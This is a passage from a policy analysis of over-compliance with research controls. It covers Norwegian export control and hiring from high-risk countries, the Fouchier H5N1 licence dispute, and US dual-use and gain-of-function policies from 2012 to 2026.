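NTNU employed the equivalent of 165 full-time researchers from what the authorities call high-risk countries in 2015 and 384 in 2021. The number more than doubled over a period that included the arrest, but these two figures alone do not show whether growth slowed after 2019.

The figures for 2022 look much worse for applicants. The university's newspaper counted 234 applications from Iran, China and Russia to NTNU's technology faculties that year and a single hire, according to Forskerforum. Competition alone might explain much of this low rate. NTNU mentions recruitment rounds for doctoral posts with 100 applicants. If each round filled one post, 234 average applicants would get only two or three posts.

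Another figure suggests a larger drop. In NTNU's letter to the ministry, one technology faculty said that it hired about 200 researchers a year and that in a tenth of cases the first choice probably came from a country covered by export control. That implies about 20 such candidates a year in that faculty. Some would have come from other countries, and anyone still waiting for a licence in December would not have counted as hired.

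Nationally, the authorities handled 107 applications for technology licences in 2020, 155 in 2021 and 177 in 2022, according to slides published by FSI, the Norwegian defence industry association. These totals don't separate universities from companies. None of the figures separates Iranians from other nationalities or covers student admissions, so they can't show whether NTNU admitted or hired fewer Iranians because of the case.

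### Other institutions

The research institute NORCE went further than NTNU. In June 2023, while the professor's conviction still stood, its leaders decided to stop hiring people with backgrounds in "red countries" such as China, Russia and Iran. Such a ban excludes people whose work would need no licence, so at least some refusals went beyond what export law required. NORCE cited "risk and security assessments", which could reflect fear of espionage as easily as fear of prosecution.

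When the Technical University of Denmark cancelled collaborations, its deputy rector cited both a risk of espionage and a risk "that we break export control regulations". The second reason is close to the motive in the test for over-compliance. Markussen links the Danish decisions to events in Norway, but he has no statement from a Danish university that the Trondheim case influenced its decisions.

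A professor can make the same choice without any ban. Nils Halberg, a biomedical researcher at the University of Bergen, told a reporter that long waits for licences tempt researchers to choose a slightly weaker candidate who can start within a couple of months over a very good one from China.

The evidence that institutions learned from each other's procedures is stronger. Sindre Bø, who worked for a council on emergency preparedness in Norwegian higher education, drew on 16 talks from an NTNU seminar for his sector memo, *Eksportkontroll* (2022). He also recommended an FBI report on Chinese risks to academia and suggested that Norwegian institutions look at how American universities such as Harvard handle export control.

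### The security case and the charge of discrimination

In its threat assessment for 2023, the Norwegian Police Security Service (PST) predicted that research and educational institutions would be used for illegal knowledge transfer, and singled out Russia, China, Iran and Pakistan (quoted in Meldahl, 2023, in *Oppdatering*). In February 2024 PST said that researchers and students from institutions linked to the Chinese military were working in Norway. According to *Export control of technology transfer and international sanctions*, guidance from the Norwegian directorate for higher education (HK-dir), foreign actors try to obtain underwater and materials technology for military use. The professor worked on materials, so the authorities had a reason to be interested in his laboratory, even if the microscope was ordinary.

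Amirshahi supports export control in principle and has no sympathy for the Iranian government, but he finds it absurd to treat every citizen of certain countries as a potential spy. He argues that many Iranians leave because they oppose the regime, and that universities that turn them away may push them into working for it. In 2022, NTNU asked the ministry to assess whether the proposed rules were compatible with Norway's discrimination law.

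The authorities look at citizenship because states may recruit their own citizens and place them in advanced research environments, according to an earlier version of HK-dir's guidance, *Export control of knowledge transfer and international sanctions*. That is a reason to check some applicants more closely, but it does not answer Amirshahi's complaint about the innocent majority, who depend on an individual assessment that comes too late to be useful. None of the twelve chapters in the ministry's 2025 guide is devoted to discrimination.

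### The 2025 amendments

In August 2025, the Foreign Ministry amended the export control regulation, replacing the broad term "knowledge transfer" with "technology transfer" and defining listed technology as specific information necessary to develop, produce or use goods. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the amendments also exempt basic research and transfers within Norway to citizens of EU, EEA and NATO countries.

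This was much narrower than the 2022 proposal, which NTNU feared would require its researchers to get a licence to publish their own findings. NTNU had asked for an exemption like the American one for information intended for publication, and the exemptions in the 2025 guide include a section on scientific publishing. The ministry maintains that the new wording on technology only clarifies the controls and doesn't change the law.

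A French postdoc is now clearly exempt, though the older guidelines had little to do with French citizens anyway. An Iranian postdoc has no nationality exemption and remains subject to the Iran regulation. Amirshahi complained about delays for people from outside NATO, and the nationality exemption does not help most of them. They must rely on the exemption for basic research, a concept that NTNU had called unclear.

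The official advice on students is also less settled than the regulation. Norway's export control directorate, DEKSA, which took over licensing in January 2025, tells universities to exercise "special vigilance" when they admit foreign students or hire researchers in sensitive fields, at both master's and doctoral level. The phrase does not specify how much vigilance is enough. The higher education directorate's newer guidance calls for assessments only for certain doctoral courses, while its older version also included master's courses. A cautious office will probably keep checking master's students. In November 2025, NTNU's instructions still included these checks and used the old term "knowledge transfer".

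There are no hiring figures from after the amendments, so it is hard to tell yet whether hiring has become less restrictive. The clearer text could still matter. The exemption for basic research worked as a defence for the professor only after a conviction and four years of legal proceedings. Markussen argues that officials should ask whether work is basic and publicly known before they decide to control it, and a written exemption at least lets a university ask the same question before it refuses anyone. It will help less when a candidate's application is waiting for review by the faculty's only security officer.

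## Pathogen research rules from the bird flu papers to 2024

Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, had to obtain an export licence before he could publish a paper on bird flu. A court ruled that his work was not basic research, so he could not use the exemption that helped to clear the professor in Trondheim ten years later. His paper and a similar one from the University of Wisconsin helped to prompt a series of US federal policies on risky pathogen research.

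### Two papers and an advisory board

In September 2011 Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his team had produced a form of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in influenza research. H5N1 rarely infected people, but more than half of those known to have caught it had died. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin had obtained a similar result. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. NIH had funded both projects.

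The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee that advises the US government, reviewed the papers before publication. According to NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), the board wanted the journals to publish the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) agreed and sent this to the authors and editors as a non-binding recommendation.

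The editors were reluctant to withhold details. *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* (Enemark 2017) quotes Bruce Alberts of *Science* as saying that full publication was the journal's default because there was no way to get the missing details to the scientists and health officials who needed them. The government said in December that it was working on a way to share them, but three months later the board still described the need as pressing.

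In January 2012, influenza researchers declared a 60-day moratorium on their own work on the bird flu virus, but it lasted about a year, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*.

In March 2012 the board met again to consider revised papers and new information, some of it classified. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. The members voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. The majority thought the paper would not enable misuse in the near term, because the viruses it described did not appear to be both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air. They also thought the data might improve surveillance, and worried that other countries would stop cooperating if the United States seemed to be withholding health information. The minority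 believed that the modified viruses were about as pathogenic as the original strain and that the paper was dangerous as written. They doubted that health agencies could make much use of the data soon.

Members of one committee therefore disagreed about what a reader could do with the same manuscript. University committees face the same difficulty under any rule that depends on the consequences of research, and they usually have less expert help.

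The restraint in these months was not over-compliance. No rule prohibited publication, and the journals did not treat the board's request as a ban. Yandell writes in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the researchers began the moratorium to allow time for rules on doing the work safely. They may also have hoped to avoid stricter rules, but that would mean they feared future law, not that they misread existing law. In February 2013, a month after the moratorium ended, HHS published criteria for the H5N1 research it would fund.

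### A licence to publish

The Dutch government had fewer options than the American one. Some officials wanted to block publication, but export control was their only legal means. EU Regulation 428/2009 required a licence to send listed dual-use technology outside the EU, and the list included highly pathogenic bird flu viruses. *Science* is an American journal, so the government treated sending it the manuscript as an export. Enemark calls this the first time a European government required an export permit for submitting a paper to an international journal.

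The Dutch health minister told parliament on 7 March 2012 that Fouchier needed a permit to distribute the details outside the EU. In April Fouchier announced that he would submit the paper without one, according to CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* (2012). A ministry spokeswoman said that deliberate or severely negligent violations carried up to six years in prison or a fine of €78,000. Fouchier then applied under protest.

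The government granted the licence on 27 April, about seven weeks after the minister's letter. The state secretary responsible, Bleker (2012), told parliament in a letter, *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)*, that he had taken into account the American board's advice and the US government's decision to follow it. His ministry added that he had also weighed freedom of research, health and safety. *Science* published the paper in June.

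Erasmus went to court over the principle, relying on the regulation's exceptions for basic scientific research and for information already in the public domain. In September 2013 the district court in Haarlem rejected both arguments. It interpreted the exceptions narrowly because the regulation existed to stop the spread of weapons. The court said Fouchier's findings went beyond known methods, and it took the willingness of *Science* to publish them as a sign that they were new. It also said the work was not basic research, because making the virus airborne was a practical goal, and that scientists could not decide for themselves whether their work qualified.

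The court's point about novelty means that the public-domain exception covers few research papers, since journals rarely publish findings that are already known. American export law takes almost the opposite approach, excluding research intended for publication from its controls.

In *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (Arms Control Law, 2015), Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch political scientist who had worked on biosecurity for the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences, said that Fouchier had called his work fundamental in the export licence dispute but had elsewhere described it as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines. He found this "not so coherent". But most scientists have to promise practical benefits to win grants, and under the Haarlem ruling such a promise could count against them.

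In mid-2015 the appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the Haarlem ruling without deciding whether the work was basic research. The judges said that Erasmus had no case because it had received its licence and so had suffered no damage, and that the district court should never have heard the matter.

Fouchier therefore no longer had a ruling against him, but he still did not know whether he had needed the licence. Van der Bruggen thought that most people involved expected the old requirement to apply, and that a scientist who objected would have to sue before asking for a licence. Such a suit could delay a paper for years. The government also expected the requirement to apply, and said in an answer published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, that the judgment left the export control system in place. *Gain-of-Function Debate*, van der Bruggen's (2015) slides for a United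 Nations meeting that August, still listed a "continuing lack of clarity" about the legal basis for licensing publications.

Fouchier's application was not over-compliance, because the authority that could prosecute him had told him to apply. If anyone went beyond the regulation, it was the government, but no court ruling on that question still stands. It is therefore unclear whether a Dutch virologist who now seeks a licence for a paper on a listed virus is over-complying or simply obeying the law.

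The evidence of over-compliance is slightly stronger for informal communication. Van der Bruggen said that Fouchier stopped discussing the disputed details before the judgment, although he had already announced his first results in Malta. Sharing the details within the EU should formally have needed no licence. But readers outside the EU can see almost anything a European journal publishes, and van der Bruggen knew of nothing in the rulings that addressed this.

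Fouchier told CIDRAP News (*Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*, 2013) that if the ruling were right, hundreds of papers a year on listed pathogens would need permits across the EU. He had an obvious interest in making the rule look unworkable. But the permit demand was unprecedented, so European scientists had presumably been publishing on listed pathogens without permits. Under the Haarlem court's interpretation, many of them had been doing too little to comply.

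The Royal Academy proposed a small permanent board to advise scientists on such questions. The government declined in October 2014, saying its export control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. The Academy regretted the decision, and van der Bruggen pointed out that neither office was independent of government. Enemark instead proposes a permit that would let a scientist send full results to a named group of colleagues. At present, an EU government that controls a paper can only allow or forbid its export, even when it is unsure which is right.

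### Two lists and a definition

The American government issued its first general policy on DURC on 29 March 2012, the day the advisory board began its second review of the bird flu papers. The policy revived a review process that the board had recommended in 2007. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* explains that the policy did not directly settle the dispute over the papers.

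The policy sorts federally funded projects in stages:

1. The project must use one of 15 listed pathogens or toxins, which included the H5N1 virus.
2. It must be reasonably likely to produce one of seven listed effects, such as making an agent more harmful or more transmissible.
3. If both apply, reviewers ask whether the project meets the general definition of DURC, which depends on how badly someone could misuse the results.
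4. If it does, the funding agency weighs the risks and benefits and reviews a plan to reduce the risks. It can refuse to fund the project if no plan is good enough.

This policy requires no review for research on a listed bacterium that would produce none of the seven effects, or for a project that would make an unlisted virus more transmissible. A companion policy from September 2014 used the same lists and gave universities and other institutions a formal role in the process.

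This design should limit over-compliance, because most life science projects will need no review beyond a check against the list of agents. Officers have to forecast effects only for the remaining few, and the open-ended question about misuse comes last.

Commentators were less satisfied with the later stages. *Biosecurity Policy in the US* (Lev and Samimian-Darash, 2014) described weighing risks against benefits as probably the most complicated part of the policy and noted how little attention it had received. *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2015) argued that the dual-use label had failed in its purpose of clearly identifying research that might need extra scrutiny.

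In *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps*, a survey of American institutions, 89 of 209 respondents at public institutions said that their workplace conducted what they considered to be dual-use research of concern. So did 25 of 92 at private non-profit institutions and 9 of 49 at private companies and other for-profit bodies, or about 35 per cent across the three groups.

This share may seem large for a policy limited to 15 agents, and some institutions may have been applying the label more broadly than they had to. But the survey counted respondents, not projects, so it does not show how much research qualified. A public university with hundreds of laboratories would count even if only one project qualified. People whose institutions handle dangerous pathogens may also have been more likely to answer.

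Scientists have complained of excessive caution. *Pandemic risk stemming from the bovine H5N1 outbreak*, an article on the spread of the virus in cattle, blames "conservative implementation" of the rules and public hostility to virology after the COVID-19 pandemic for preventing or deterring research on how influenza viruses might evolve. This could describe a university that reviews too much, a funder that approves too little, or a scientist who avoids the work for fear of publicity. Only the university would be over-complying in the sense used here, and the article does not estimate how many projects each stopped. The complaint is reasonable from people who want the research done, but it is not evidence that institutions avoided listed agents.

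The penalties under these policies were also milder than those Fouchier faced. The US Congressional Research Service briefing *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that no overarching federal law provides for oversight of laboratory safety and security with enforceable legal penalties. A separate programme controls who may possess or transfer certain dangerous agents. For other work, an institution's main worry would be losing federal money. That threat can still be serious, as the Pentagon's audit of Chinese partnerships showed.

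### The funding pause of October 2014

In the summer of 2014, federal laboratories accidentally shipped live anthrax and a dangerous influenza strain, and staff found forgotten samples of live smallpox. These accidents involved existing pathogens, but they led the government to reconsider experiments that could produce more dangerous ones. On 17 October it paused new funding for some gain-of-function research, a broad term for work that gives an organism new or stronger properties.

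The pause covered projects reasonably expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or better able to spread among them through the air. (SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses.) Its rules for current research depended on the type of funding. HHS said in *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014) that it had stopped the affected work under contracts, and that the pause was voluntary for scientists with grants.

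NIH first identified 18 projects that the pause might cover and wrote to the scientists in charge, asking them to assess whether it did. In November 2014 the department said that talks about particular experiments were continuing and that the number might change. It did not say how many of the 18 involved influenza, SARS or MERS.

A project could resume if NIH reviewed the experiments and concluded that they had never met the criteria, or if the head of the funding agency found in writing that the work was urgently necessary for public health or national security. Only the first kind of release would suggest that the initial selection had been too broad, but a total of released projects would count both.

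The announcement left many researchers unsure how to proceed, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*. One summary, the Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*, described the pause as applying to projects intended to enhance a virus. The department's test was whether a scientist could reasonably anticipate that result, whatever the intent. A virologist who relied on the summary might have carried on with an experiment that was likely to produce a more dangerous virus, because that was not its purpose.

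Over-compliance does not describe what happened in most of the 18 projects. A university that stopped work when its contract ended the funding had no choice. A scientist who accepted the voluntary pause could in theory have refused, but the request came from the agency that would judge the next grant application. NIH, the funder, first selected projects broadly and then checked the selection, so it was responsible for any excess at that stage.

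A university that stopped other research because it feared the pause might cover it would have been over-complying. The department had excluded, in writing, computer modelling, work on isolated genes that produced no infectious virus, and most testing of naturally occurring strains. It also said that flu surveillance should continue. Scientists in doubt could ask their funding agency, which promised to decide case by case.

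The government expected its review to take 12 months, but the pause lasted more than three years. NIH lifted it in December 2017, when HHS adopted a framework for deciding whether to fund research on "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". The framework covered pathogens based on what they might do rather than whether they appeared on a list of 15.

### Work the lists missed

The pause is evidence that the DURC lists were too narrow, because the government evidently thought that some experiments outside them were dangerous enough to stop. The pause covered every kind of influenza virus, including mild strains, and the SARS and MERS viruses, which were not among the 15 agents.

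European law had a similar gap. In 2013 Fouchier was part of a group planning research on H7N9, another bird flu virus, which had infected 135 people in China and killed 43. Some of the planned studies might have made the virus more transmissible. Fouchier told CIDRAP News that the Haarlem ruling would not affect the studies because H7N9 was not on the EU list. He thought the list had no sensible connection to the danger of biological weapons. Reading the list this exactly is not over-compliance, but a regulator could fairly ask whether the difference between the two viruses justified treating them differently.

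Federal policy also generally did not cover privately funded research, apart from the controls on possessing and transferring dangerous agents. A company could therefore do work with its own money that a university would have to submit for review.

The bird flu papers also show that an institution can follow the rules and still notice a problem late. A 2004 National Research Council report had listed making a pathogen more transmissible among the seven kinds of experiment most likely to have weapons potential. NIH funded Fouchier's project a few years later. According to van der Bruggen, the project went through all the required safety and security checks, and nobody told Fouchier he had broken a rule. Fouchier had served on the advisory board for the Dutch biosecurity code of conduct. The dispute over publication began only after the project had produced results. The American advisory board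 cited this kind of delay as a reason to identify dual-use problems early in the research.

It is harder to tell whether institutions later under-reported work that was on the lists. The survey found that institutions with larger biosafety teams were more likely to conduct DURC. This may be because institutions with more dangerous research hire more staff, or because small teams miss projects that larger ones would catch and then answer in good faith that they have none. Auditors could distinguish between these explanations by applying the lists to a sample of projects at small institutions, including projects that nobody had reported.

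Respondents at government institutions were the most likely to report such work, with 28 of 54 saying yes, compared with 5 of 29 at commercial institutions. That difference could also reflect the kind of research each does. Many companies never work with the listed agents, so the low commercial figure is not evidence of concealment.

### The wider policy of 2024

In 2022 NIH and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy began reviewing whether the existing rules were adequate. According to *Improved understanding of biorisk for research involving microbial modification*, their review covered both DURC policies and the 2017 framework. In May 2024 the White House office issued a replacement that brought DURC and research on enhanced pandemic pathogens under one policy.

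The COVID-19 pandemic was the main reason for widening the rules. Critics also worried about American-funded experiments in Wuhan on bat viruses distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* reported that more studies would need special review, but fewer than under the previous year's proposal. Many scientists had feared that proposal would complicate work on low-risk pathogens such as cold viruses and herpesviruses.

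The narrower text satisfied people on both sides. Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who had wanted stricter rules, called it "a very big step forward". Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology, which had worried about overreach, thought on an early reading that it struck a good balance. Neither could yet know how university offices would apply it. Narrowing a rule may not prevent broad caution if the staff who apply it remember the earlier proposal or cannot tell what the final version covers.

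Institutions had a year to prepare for the policy, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. They wrote implementation plans and procedures, and some may have begun using the wider categories early. Any that did would have reviewed more research than the rules then in force required, though a new procedure usually needs a trial. On 5 May, the White House ordered that the policy be revised or replaced.

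## The American ban on dangerous gain-of-function research, 2025 to 2026

On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. The order required agencies to end funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and in countries with inadequate oversight. Agencies also had to suspend such research in the United States until the White House science office wrote a replacement for the 2024 policy. The order allowed 120 days for this, but the office took more than 14 months.

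The order's stated reasons were that this research could cause widespread deaths and that the Biden administration had overseen it too loosely while funding life science research in China. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, said at the signing that the work does not protect people from pandemics and might accidentally cause one. Britschgi (2025) reports in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* that Bhattacharya and the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., have both claimed that such research in Wuhan created the virus behind COVID-19. The virus's origin is still disputed.

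The order covers research on an infectious agent or toxin that seeks or achieves at least one of seven outcomes:

1. making the agent more harmful
2. disrupting a useful immune response to it, or weakening a vaccine
3. making it resistant to useful drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
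6. making a human population more susceptible to it
7. creating or rebuilding an agent that is extinct or eradicated

To fall under the order, research also had to be capable of causing "significant societal consequences", which the order did not define. Under the 2012 policy, an officer could clear most projects by checking them against a list of 15 agents and toxins. The order named no agents, so an officer had to consider the possible outcomes of almost any project on a disease-causing microbe.

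### Twelve days to search

On 18 June 2025 NIH told every institution it funded to review its current research for work that met the definition. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) set a deadline of 30 June and extended the review to collaborations that received no NIH money. NIH also announced that it would accept no requests for exceptions, although the order had left room for them by requiring agencies to report any exception to the science office for review.

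The University of Michigan (2025) gave faculty who thought their work might qualify until 25 June to fill in a self-assessment form or contact the biosafety committee's staff, who would help them decide. The form's name referred to the categories of the 2024 policy, which the order was replacing, but Michigan had little else to use. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that it was unclear whether the old distinction between DURC and gain-of-function research would survive.

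A search like this can lead institutions to report too many projects or too few. Professors had a reason not to report a borderline project, because they risked losing its funding and had no way to ask for an exception. Their university had more reason to report it, because an undisclosed project could endanger its other grants. Nobody seems to have published a count of the reported projects, so it is not known which tendency was stronger.

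### Why NIH suspended tuberculosis research

NIH also searched its own grants and had suspended more than 40 awards by late July. At least 22 of them concerned tuberculosis, according to Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV. The group also cites a letter, obtained by *Science*, in which NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, listed another 172 awards for possible suspension.

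The bacterium that causes tuberculosis was not among the 15 agents on the 2012 list, but NIH flagged 12 of the suspended tuberculosis awards under the third outcome, which covers drug resistance. Developing better tuberculosis drugs requires studying how the bacterium survives the existing ones. Treatment Action Group says most of the studies used common techniques to find the genes involved in resistance, persistence or escape from the immune system, and that some aimed to weaken the bacterium. In a letter on behalf of 40 organisations, the American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) complained that NIH had stopped experiments that tuberculosis researchers had done safely for more than 40 years.

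The broad reading came from NIH's leadership. Staff at NIAID, its infectious disease institute, had listed projects that might fall under the order, then removed those they judged fell outside it. NIH called the removals inappropriate in a public statement, reposted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. Memoli told the staff to submit the full list for a temporary pause, and NIH left the final decisions to the policy that the science office was still writing. Treatment Action Group, citing the Washington Post, says Memoli added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH reviewers had considered safe.

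The order suspended research that met its definition, not research that might meet it. That definition begins by referring to research that enhances an agent's ability to cause disease or increases its transmissibility, and a study that only identifies resistance genes arguably does neither. There is still a reasonable argument for pausing first and deciding later if the pause is short, because a laboratory strain that resisted an important drug would be a hazard if it escaped. But this pause was not short. In July 2026, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirmed that everything NIH had identified as potentially dangerous gain-of-function research was still on hold. NIH may have cleared some projects in the meantime, but there seems to be no public count of them.

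Some critics thought that NIH had missed the most dangerous work. Britschgi reports that the 40 suspensions included almost no virology, and that opponents of gain-of-function research also criticised the list for stopping low-risk work on bacteria and fungi. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and one of the best-known opponents, said that dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu viruses met the definition, and blamed NIH's virology staff for failing to report them. He seems to have inferred this from the list, but if he is right, NIH was applying the order too broadly to bacteria and fungi and hardly at all to viruses.

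As with the funding pause of 2014, any excess was NIH's and not the universities'.

### The definition of July 2026

The replacement policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July, and the government released it on 28 July. It keeps the seven outcomes but broadens much of the wording around them.

| | Order of May 2025 | Policy of July 2026 |
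|---|---|---|
| What the research is on | Infectious agents and toxins that could cause disease | Any biological agent that can harm a living thing, spoil food or materials, or damage natural resources |
| Link to the outcome | Seeks or achieves it | Seeks it, achieves it or has a substantial risk of achieving it |
| Susceptible population (sixth outcome) | Human | Human, animal or plant |
| Reference to causing disease or spreading more easily | In the opening sentence of the definition | Only among the seven outcomes |
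| Societal consequences | Undefined | Defined, with examples |

The new definition of "significant negative societal consequences" covers any event with substantially negative effects on public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and trade losses in an important agricultural commodity. The effects can include an "information hazard", so a result might qualify because of what readers could do with it. Smaller effects in several sectors can also add up to a significant one.

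The examples give committees some idea of how bad the harm has to be. They help less with how likely it has to be, since the research only needs to be work that "could" lead to the harm.

Agencies may not fund research that seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of the outcomes if the consequences could be serious. The policy also has a separate class for doubtful cases, called potential dangerous gain-of-function research. This class covers research that "could potentially" produce one of the outcomes, with equally serious consequences, and an agency may fund it after an outside review.

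The policy does not define "substantial risk". It does define "has the potential", which means that relevant experts would generally expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", rather than regard it as technically possible but highly unlikely. If this definition also covers "could potentially", a committee has to decide whether a risk is highly unlikely or non-trivial, and then whether a non-trivial risk is substantial. The policy gives no figure for either boundary.

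A scientist whose federally funded project has not had the outside review should halt it if it "meets or has the potential to meet the definition of potential DGOF research" (DGOF stands for dangerous gain-of-function). Read literally, this covers work that only might meet a definition of potentially dangerous research. The rule therefore already includes much of the caution that institutions might otherwise have added themselves. A university that stops a doubtful project under this clause is probably following the policy rather than over-complying, even if the project proves harmless.

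### From attestation to outside review

Before applying for federal money, a scientist must decide whether the project falls into either class and attest to the answer in writing. The U.S. Government policy lists the kinds of risk to consider as "biological, physical, technological, informational, epistemic, etc." The university must then attest that it has evaluated the proposal and that the scientist's answer is correct. The university appoints an official to certify every application.

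If the answer is no, the proposal goes to the agency in the usual way. If it may be yes, the scientist must bring in an institutional review committee of at least five members with expertise in the life sciences and no conflict of interest. The scientist and the committee then write an initial analysis of the risks and benefits before the university submits the proposal.

The funding agency checks the attestations and can flag projects the university did not. If it is seriously considering a flagged proposal, the scientist and the committee must write a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks. The plan must include changes to the experiments that ensure no dangerous gain-of-function research takes place. The policy also says the plan is not for carrying out potential dangerous gain-of-function research, which is confusing because an agency may fund that class of work after review.

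The full assessment then goes to a single government-wide review body. Its members will include experts in microbiology, medicine, security, law enforcement and ethics. The body should send its recommendation within 90 days of receiving the materials, "to the extent practicable". It can finish within 30 days in a declared health or agricultural emergency, or when the research is critical to national security. The agency makes the final decision.

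The committee reviews a funded project at least once a year. If at any time the work may meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientist must stop immediately and notify the university and the agency within 24 hours.

The outside body may audit up to 25 per cent of negative attestations each year, but there is no matching check for attestations that were too cautious. If a university flags a harmless project and the agency rejects it on its scientific merits, the university may never learn that flagging it was unnecessary. Langevoort and Rasmussen described much the same gap in feedback in legal advice.

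The penalties include immediate loss of current federal funding and a ban of up to five years on federal life science money. They can apply to the institution as well as the scientist, because an agency may treat a researcher's violation as the employer's. Grounds for the ban include deliberately false attestations and failure to "recognize and report" unexpected dangerous research. The second could describe an honest mistake. Recipients must also agree that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay them. A false statement violates the False Claims Act only if it is material, so a university that signs this term gives up much of one possible defence.

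### When the cheapest course is not to apply

Suppose a plant scientist wants to find out whether a common mould that spoils strawberries will become resistant to a new fungicide. Growers need to know, so she plans to expose the mould to the fungicide in a closed laboratory.

The mould is a biological agent under the policy because it spoils food. Resistance would match the third outcome, which includes resistance to treatments useful in agriculture. The project is therefore harmless only if the consequences could not be serious, and the policy lists losses in an agricultural commodity as an example of serious consequences. The scientist is almost certain that a few dishes of mould will not cause such losses, but she and the university must still attest to that.

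Suppose the grant would be worth $100,000 to the university and she has a one in five chance of getting it. Applying is then worth $20,000 before any costs. The university has three options (all the figures are invented):

- It can attest that the project is not covered. Say auditors check one in four such attestations and disagree with one in 50 of those they check, and the agency imposes the full ban in one in 25 of those disagreements. The chance of a ban is then one in 5,000. For a university that receives $100 million a year in federal life science money, a five-year ban costs $500 million, so the expected loss is $100,000.
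- It can flag the project as a potential case. The first analysis takes $12,000 of staff time. There is a one in four chance that the agency will want the full assessment, at $40,000, which adds $10,000 on average.
- It can decide not to apply.

| Option | Expected gain | Expected cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attest that the project is not covered | $20,000 | $100,000 | −$80,000 |
| Flag it as a potential case | $20,000 | $22,000 | −$2,000 |
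| Do not apply | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The university does best by dropping the project. If the grant were worth $2 million and the costs stayed the same, applying would be worth $400,000 and the university would do best by flagging the project. On these figures, universities drop small harmless projects and put large ones through a review they do not need.

The result depends heavily on the one-in-5,000 chance. If agencies impose the ban only on people who lie, an honest negative attestation carries almost no risk and is clearly the best option. The break-even point is one in 25,000, and no office can estimate a chance that small for a policy with no enforcement record. Agencies could help by promising not to impose the ban for an honest answer given after a documented check, which the policy does not currently promise.

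The policy does not formally cover institutions without federal funding, but it "strongly" encourages them to adopt equivalent procedures. Not doing so may harm their future eligibility for federal grants and contracts, so a company that hopes to win a government contract has a reason to follow rules that do not yet bind it.

### Computer models and foreign partners

The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even if scientists use software to design new biological agents. If a proposal includes plans to make the agent, the usual rules apply. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor work that combines biology with artificial intelligence.

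This exception removes the prohibition, but a university would presumably still need an attestation for a project done entirely on computers. The policy's definition of life sciences research includes bioinformatics, and institutions must evaluate all their life sciences research.

The exception also does not apply if the work "involves an entity of concern". Agencies may not fund life sciences research in a country of concern, or research outside the United States by an institution or individual of concern, even if the research is harmless. The 2025 order gives China as its example of a country of concern. If China is one, a crop disease model that an American professor builds with a colleague in Beijing would lose its federal funding.

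But a Chinese postdoc who works on the same model in Ohio is not doing research abroad, so under the policy's definition her presence should not make the project ineligible. A compliance office that reads only the word "involves" might exclude her anyway, over-complying as some universities did when they restricted permitted ties with China.

### Supporters and critics

In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), Simon Wain-Hobson, who writes weekly essays for the campaign group Biosafety Now, welcomes the ban on experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. He supports the class of potential cases because no list could cover every dangerous experiment. He also praises the policy for including mirror organisms, which scientists would build from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. He notes that the policy does not name the countries of concern, but is dismissive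 of anyone who cannot guess them.

Ebright argued in 2025 that the new policy did not need to be elaborate. He wanted it to reaffirm the order's definition with limited clarification, monitor the research, and withdraw federal funding from institutions that broke the rules. The final text does most of this, but it changes the definition more than he proposed.

ASM objects that the policy "broadly defines" categories of research that the country needs to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, saw some value in holding other countries to American standards. At home, he wanted the government to invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work. ASM represents the scientists who would lose funding. The policy states that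 it does not affect the development of essential medical products, and a footnote calls for weighing medical benefits against possible harm. But a basic study of tuberculosis may be many years from any product.

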